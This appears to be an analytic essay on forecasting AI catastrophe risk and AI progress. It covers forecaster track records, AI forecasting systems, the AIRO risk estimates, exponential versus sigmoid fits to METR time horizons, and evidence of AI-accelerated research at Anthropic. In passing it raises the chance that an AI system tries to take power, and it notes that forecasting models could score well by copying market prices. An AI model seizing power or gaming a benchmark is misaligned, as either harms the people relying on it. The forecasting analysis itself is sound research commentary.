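In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the basic question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered at least 10%, so the higher group must have averaged more than 28% to produce that mean. "The typical researcher says 5%" is accurate, but it leaves out a large minority who gave much higher figures, even if some of them wrote 50% only to mean "I don't know".

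## Which forecasters have been accurate, human and AI

The 2022 tournament has begun to supply the records needed to give more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how the participants had done.

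### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the participants' 3rd percentile.

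However, individual participants did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both algorithms do well on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

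The groups differed most on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI systems actually achieved.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
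| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' error was larger. If the four results were independent evidence, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But a forecaster who misjudged the general pace of AI would be wrong on all four. If the four results are treated as a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by something closer to the ratio of the averages, 2.5 to 1.

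The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore be due as much to a general expectation of change as to knowledge of the technology.

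The institute also hoped to learn whether more accurate forecasters see more danger or less. Across the tournament's participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill and the rest luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero in a group this small. So far, the tournament gives no reason to favor either the low estimates or the high ones.

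### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Newer forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. In March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. He later made formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel.

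| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | below Todd's | 32% | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
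| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | no comparable figure | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The median LEAP expert's forecast of 14% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

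Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a forecaster who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has also been fairly accurate. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, but its forecast for the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 was $38 billion, well below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

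The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, but so many people make predictions about AI that some will be right by chance, so one success is weak evidence of skill.

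Like the tournament's misses, these are not independent. Todd attributes his errors largely to one judgment. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast values halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He reports that his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

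Forecasters who had already seen the faster trend could do quite well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% just before the survey began. The median respondent forecast 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were less accurate for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against an actual 72.6%), and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (20 points too low). Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, but the larger errors in this survey were again underestimates.

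### From a good record to a risk estimate

Anyone who uses these records to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk deserves more weight is assuming that forecasters who have been accurate so far are skilled. They are also assuming that this skill extends to deadlines decades away, and from benchmarks and prices to disasters without precedent.

Past accuracy does show some skill, since the gap between the tournament's participants and the public is too large to be luck. But it does little to distinguish the participants from each other, because the groups whose risk estimates differ most had nearly the same scores.

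Little is known about whether forecasting skill lasts over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found little of value, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. The tournament will provide some evidence when its next questions resolve in 2030, but only over eight years, about a tenth of the period to 2100. One of those questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

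The step from ordinary questions to unprecedented disasters is the weakest. A forecaster can earn an excellent record by predicting that little will change, and the record stays excellent until something does. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) illustrates this with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening, so that it occurs about once in 50 years. Suppose that one forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that the first ten years pass quietly, and after each quiet year the second forecaster has the better Brier score. If the catastrophe arrives in year 50, the first forecaster's penalties add up to 0.98 and the second's to 1.00. Half a century of scoring, including the catastrophe itself, barely separates the right answer from a reckless one. (A logarithmic score would penalize the second forecaster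 infinitely, but it too would have ranked her first for 49 years.)

Accuracy in one field may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, which they did by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Her example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older set of predictions whose technical claims mostly held up, unlike most of its political and cultural claims. She thinks politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

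Her distinction suggests that forecasters who have been right about the speed of AI deserve more weight only on when powerful AI will arrive. Nobody has a tested record on whether governments would react in time or whether an AI system would try to take power. By the same reasoning, a superforecaster whose low estimate rests on slow progress has good reason to raise it after the misses of 2025 and 2026, while one whose estimate rests on how hard it would be to kill everyone has much less reason to do so.

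### AI models reach parity

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a scaffold, a program that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds and similar infections was to halve by 2040. The system answered 7% within five minutes, citing 212 sources, for $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts agree closely, but both AI systems may have relied on the same web pages, and nobody will know before 2040 whether any of the forecasts is right.

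ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a larger test. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to statistical series, such as share prices. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

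"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were around 0.15. All of these results are compatible with a small real difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions, which becomes less reliable with time.

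Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally work in teams and are more accurate that way. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its other main objection is easy to check. ForecastBench shows models the market price on market questions, so a model could score well by copying it. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices and found that none was reliably more accurate, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the prices. Copying can't help a model forecast extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen, so no market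 has a meaningful price for it.

Results from the forecasting site Metaculus also point towards parity, and they don't rely on a human baseline from 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The top four individual forecasters were still human professionals. An AI won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

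### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The institute selects the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

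These were the unweighted medians on September 10, 2026, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The last column spreads the risk from AI evenly over the time since the previous deadline.

| Deadline | AI as proximate cause | Any cause | Added AI risk per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14 |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.28 |
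| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.13 |

On these figures, the risk from AI is near zero now, rises steeply, and is highest between 2030 and 2050. AI accounts for about 70% of the total risk by 2050. The LEAP experts forecast a lower total risk and attribute about half of it to AI.

For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts from four models, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median is the average of the middle two, so if it is 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore agree fairly closely, and Opus 5 is the outlier. The median is also sensitive to which models are included. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even though the danger had not changed. New models regularly reach the top of the index, so a reader who sees the median jump should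 first check whether the four models are still the same.

The institute chooses the models for general capability, not forecasting accuracy. The two tend to go together, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that skill at reasoning about science does not guarantee skill at predicting it. AIRO's models are also different from the specialized systems at the top of ForecastBench.

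AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. In September the median prediction for March 10, 2027 was 176. Each model then estimates the risks again, assuming that the score will reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level to which it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption raised the estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points.

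### How independent the models are

Averaging the forecasts of four models improves accuracy less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has the same typical size and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n models then multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With no correlation, averaging four models halves the typical error. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error by 8%, and averaging even 241 models would reduce it by only about 11%.

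In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models from 33 developers the basic extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, without access to the web. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who had answered the same question. The models' agreement does not confirm the estimate. Models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models.

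More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern doesn't fit simple averaging and is hard to interpret. More capable models may understand the danger better, but then one would expect newer models to give higher estimates than older ones, and they did not.

AIRO's models can look up current events, LEAP's results, the 2022 tournament and Hubinger's post, so they need not rely on what they learned in training. Consulting other people's forecasts is sensible, and good human forecasters do it too. But AIRO's 6% may be partly based on the LEAP experts' 2%, so it would be misleading to average them as if they were independent.

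Small weekly changes also call for caution. Kauk asked every model the same question five times. Only about half of the variation among single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between repeated answers under the same conditions. AIRO uses a different procedure, but its models choose new searches in each run, so some of its weekly movement is probably noise too.

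A more varied ensemble would help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that groups of models gain most from accurate members that make different errors. On Metaculus questions from 2025, its best set of five forecasts drew on four different models. But variety is not enough without accuracy. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the best ten.

### Conditional, causal and very rare events

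ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests consist mainly of ordinary questions with near deadlines. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the kinds to which AI forecasters' success may not carry over. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI models on conditional questions. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to grasp the concept fully. Experts told Alexander that newer models were probably better but still behind top superforecasters. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is a conditional forecast, so it deserves less trust than the models' general record suggests.

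Causal questions are harder still. The factor of 1.42 reflects what else the models predict for a world where AI scores are high. Such a world may also have looser regulation or fiercer competition between companies, and these could raise the risk by themselves. A government therefore can't use the factor to estimate how much safer people would be if it slowed AI down. That estimate requires holding the other circumstances fixed, which AI models can at least attempt by working through hundreds of combinations. Real history runs only once, so the institute tests the method on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

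Alexander's list also includes progress in AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly failed to predict with methods that work elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but this one followed several years of underestimating AI progress. If AIRO's models also underestimate it, their risk figures are probably too low to the extent that the danger depends on fast progress.

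Forecasts of very rare events are nearly impossible to test directly. Suppose a model assigns a 0.47% probability to each of 200 independent disasters, and none happens. Even if 0.47% were exactly right, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no disasters, so the result could not show that the model's estimates were too high. The chance of seeing none would fall below 1% only with about 1,000 such forecasts.

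### Consistency checks

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) ask a model several logically related questions and measure how much a trader could earn from contradictions in its answers. Their example is a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. By the model's estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and also for one worth $1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells the model both tickets at that price collects $1.20, pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins.

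Models with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The correlation was strong, so consistency can be an early sign of accuracy, at least on the kind of questions Paleka and colleagues tested.

AIRO's published medians pass the easiest consistency checks. The probabilities rise with later deadlines, and AI-caused catastrophes are never more likely than catastrophes from all causes. The conditional forecasts allow a harder check, because a model's overall forecast must equal the average of its forecasts for faster and slower progress, weighted by how likely each is. If the risk in the faster half of outcomes is typically 1.42 times the overall forecast, the risk in the slower half must be about 0.58 times the overall forecast, or 0.27% by 2030. A model's forecasts would then be inconsistent if slower progress left the risk unchanged.

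AIRO's forecasts could pass every consistency check and still all be too high or too low. Dividing all of its unconditional figures by ten would give a 0.6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. These figures would be as consistent with one another as the originals, and a trader betting against them couldn't be sure of a profit without knowing what will happen.

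## Growth curves that fit the same data

AIRO's estimates may be too high or too low partly because its models have AI improving faster or slower than it will. Past data don't show whether the modelled growth is too fast or too slow, because several growth curves fit the data about equally well. Within five years, however, one of these curves rises without limit and another has almost levelled off.

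### Four curves

Let H₀ be today's value of a measure that can meaningfully double, such as METR's time horizon, and let H(t) be its value after t months. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time T:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Steadily growing inputs can produce this curve. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the number of researchers grew at a roughly constant percentage rate before AI contributed much to research. Together with growing computing power, this made up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

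In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If every doubling is shorter by a fraction r, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

This total stays below T/r for every n. The corresponding curve is H(t) = H₀ / (1 − rt/T)^k, with k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − r), which goes to infinity as t approaches T/r. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before that date. The usual reason for expecting this kind of growth is that better AI systems speed up AI research, which leads to further improvements sooner. If ideas get harder to find and nothing compensates, r is negative and each doubling takes longer than the last.

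A logistic curve has a ceiling K:

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × e^(−gt))

Here g, equal to ln 2 / T, is the growth rate when the curve is far below its ceiling. Using this curve means assuming that something runs out. An epidemic slows when few people remain to infect, and AI progress could slow if chips and electricity, useful training data or investors' money ran short.

Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI is ten doublings away and that the first doubling will take six months. Ten doublings multiply today's value by 1,024, which would turn a time horizon of one 40-hour week into about 20 years of full-time work. The table gives the multiple of today's value under four assumptions.

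| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes six months | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 5 years |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 4.3 | 29 | 415 | no finite value | 3.3 years |
| Each doubling is 10% longer | 3.8 | 12 | 31 | 155 | 8 years |
| Ceiling at 100 times today's value | 3.9 | 14 | 39 | 91 | forever |

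If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 39 months, and infinitely many would fit into 6/0.1 = 60 months. If each takes 10% more time instead, ten doublings take 6 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 96 months. A curve with a ceiling of 100 never reaches 1,024.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

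After one year, the highest and lowest values in the table are only 15% apart. The larger differences appear too late to inform a forecast made today.

The logistic curve is especially hard to recognize early. Its percentage growth rate is g × (1 − H/K), which is still 99% of g when H is at 1% of the ceiling K, and 90% of g when H is at 10%. A measure can therefore look almost exponential when it is little more than three doublings from its limit.

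Estimating the ceiling from such data is close to hopeless. Suppose that the forecaster somehow knows the early pace exactly, so that unlimited growth would multiply the measure by 16 in two years. She then measures the actual increase and solves the logistic equation for K:

| Measured increase after two years | Implied ceiling, as a multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|
| 14-fold | 105 |
| 15-fold | 225 |
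| 15.5-fold | 465 |
| 16-fold | none |

A 7% error in one measurement doubles the estimated ceiling, and a 14% error removes it. The forecaster also has to estimate the early pace of growth from the same noisy data, which makes the ceiling even more uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

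### METR's trend

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential curve. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fit the data much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which is a form of superexponential growth. The time horizon doubled about every seven months.

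Later data showed faster growth. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. Brackets show confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
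| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time falls as the starting date moves later. Either gradual acceleration or a single switch around 2024 from one exponential to a faster one would produce this pattern. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the AI models did not change.

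Horizons have since outgrown the tasks that METR used to measure them:

| Model | Reported by METR | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Mythos. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or almost two years of progress at six months per doubling. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that Joel Becker of METR said the organization was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements.

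The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 took people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that took at least eight hours, METR had timed people on just five and relied on estimates for the rest. In a note that March, METR (2026) examined how this shortage affected its results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance had improved. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and removing them made it steeper.

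These errors affect the height of the line more than its slope. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would change the date of any milestone by about five months. One possible bias that remains untested is that more skilled people may have done METR's more difficult tasks. If so, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the slope would be wrong as well.

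Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range during 2024, so some of the rapid growth measured since then may come from using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend.

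In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks by adding ones that take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, lies within the January interval for models since 2023. The time horizons therefore support a fast exponential but give no clear sign of further acceleration during 2026.

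Even the fast exponential surprised people who knew the data well. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By November, models had reached about 40 hours, or one working week.

### A sigmoid that put the turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the best-known argument for flattening in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, released in February 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it as a position paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

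Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half of its ceiling and starts to gain less each month, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had estimated horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for the best models of April and July 2025, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

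Ge and colleagues found that the sigmoid fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison favors the sigmoid. It has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and they chose those parameters to minimize mean squared error, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

Fitting a curve to horizons in minutes gives different weight to each AI model than fitting it to their logarithms. Suppose that a curve overestimates a newer model's 160-minute horizon by 10% and an older model's four-minute horizon by a factor of two. In minutes, the squared errors are 256 and 16, so the newer model's error counts 16 times as much. In logarithms, the older model's error counts about 50 times as much as the newer one's. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons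 happened to rise by similar amounts during 2025. A fit in logarithms uses the whole record but may be slow to reflect a recent change.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a cause. In their second model, a system's capability is its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, with an estimated inflection point of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. As improvement from one technology slows, the next drives growth, so the product can look exponential for years and then level off once the last component matures. Further growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

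Measurements soon contradicted the simple sigmoid. Later in February, METR reported the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, at least roughly three times the sigmoid's ceiling. Even the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The new set of tasks had raised some estimates, but by 55% at most, far too little to explain the difference.

The two-part model held up a little longer because it roughly matched METR's original seven-month trend until July 2026 and fell below it only afterwards. By November, actual horizons were above that trend. The model's defenders could reply that a new breakthrough arrived in the meantime, and they may be right, but then they need a way to identify breakthroughs that doesn't rely on the growth those breakthroughs are supposed to explain. Otherwise they can account for any amount of progress after the fact by adding a new sigmoid.

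Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were. They did not claim to have proved that AI would plateau. Their curve failed, but their point about fragility still holds, because a researcher in November 2025 could choose between two formulas that both fitted 15 data points well, even though one leveled off below four hours and the other had no upper limit.

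### How long an unexplained trend should last

Every exponential ends, but we can't infer from this alone when it will end. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives examples of forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. Year after year, official projections showed solar power installations leveling off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilize in countries where they kept falling. Alexander's top example is a forecast by Ge and colleagues.

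Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an epidemiologist can count the people left to infect. For AI, forecasters can estimate how many data centers companies will build, but they don't know why larger models keep getting better or whether researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. When forecasters don't understand what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

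The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years and the fraction u of its life is over, its full length is a/u. It will last at least r more years if a/u is at least a + r, which means that u is at most a/(a + r). Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of lasting at least r more years is

a / (a + r)

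The trend's median remaining life equals its current age, a. Many people date the start of rapid scaling to 2019, which makes a seven years. Alexander calculates that the chance of the trend ending within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts another five years, long enough for ten doublings at six months each, is 7/12, or 58%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend. Someone who thinks that reasoning models began a new trend in late 2024 would set a at about two years, which gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within two years and only a 29% chance that it lasts five more. The rule doesn't determine which starting date is right. Alexander's examples are also all cases where people predicted flattening too early, so they don't show how often such predictions come true, and the airspeed records in his own graph did flatten.

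Lindy's law is less useful as a forecast than as an answer to people who expect a plateau merely because all exponentials end. To support that expectation, they need to name the limit and estimate when AI will reach it. But the law applies to any change in the trend, including faster growth, so it gives no reason to rule out acceleration either.

### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster growth comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

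The main public figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other calculations gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though neither 1.3 nor three times would have surprised it. Anthropic's models had improved rather slowly in earlier years, which inflates the ratio. They may also have improved more on benchmarks than on the work that benchmarks represent.

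METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR said it had no decisive evidence.

A doubled pace does not by itself establish superexponential growth. Three kinds of change could look alike for a while:

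- One unusually good model moves the line up, after which progress continues at the old rate.
- The rate of progress rises once and stays there.
- The rate keeps rising.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos fits reasonably well if only publicly released models count. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to sustain, because they kept improving at the faster rate. But comparing one earlier period with one later period cannot show whether the rate of improvement rose once or keeps rising, which would take at least a third period.

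A forecast depends heavily on whether the pace of growth doubled once or keeps doubling. Suppose the doubling time has fallen from six months to three. Ten more doublings would take two and a half years if it stays at three months, but only about a year and a half if the pace continues to double every year.

Cotra argues that continued acceleration is the natural expectation, but her calculation also shows what could prevent it. AI capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms previously supplied half of the growth and training runs keep expanding as before, doubling the total pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labor and experiments equal weight, so without more experiments, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, and tripling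 it takes nine times as much labor. She estimates that labor must increase four to nine times, and perhaps ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

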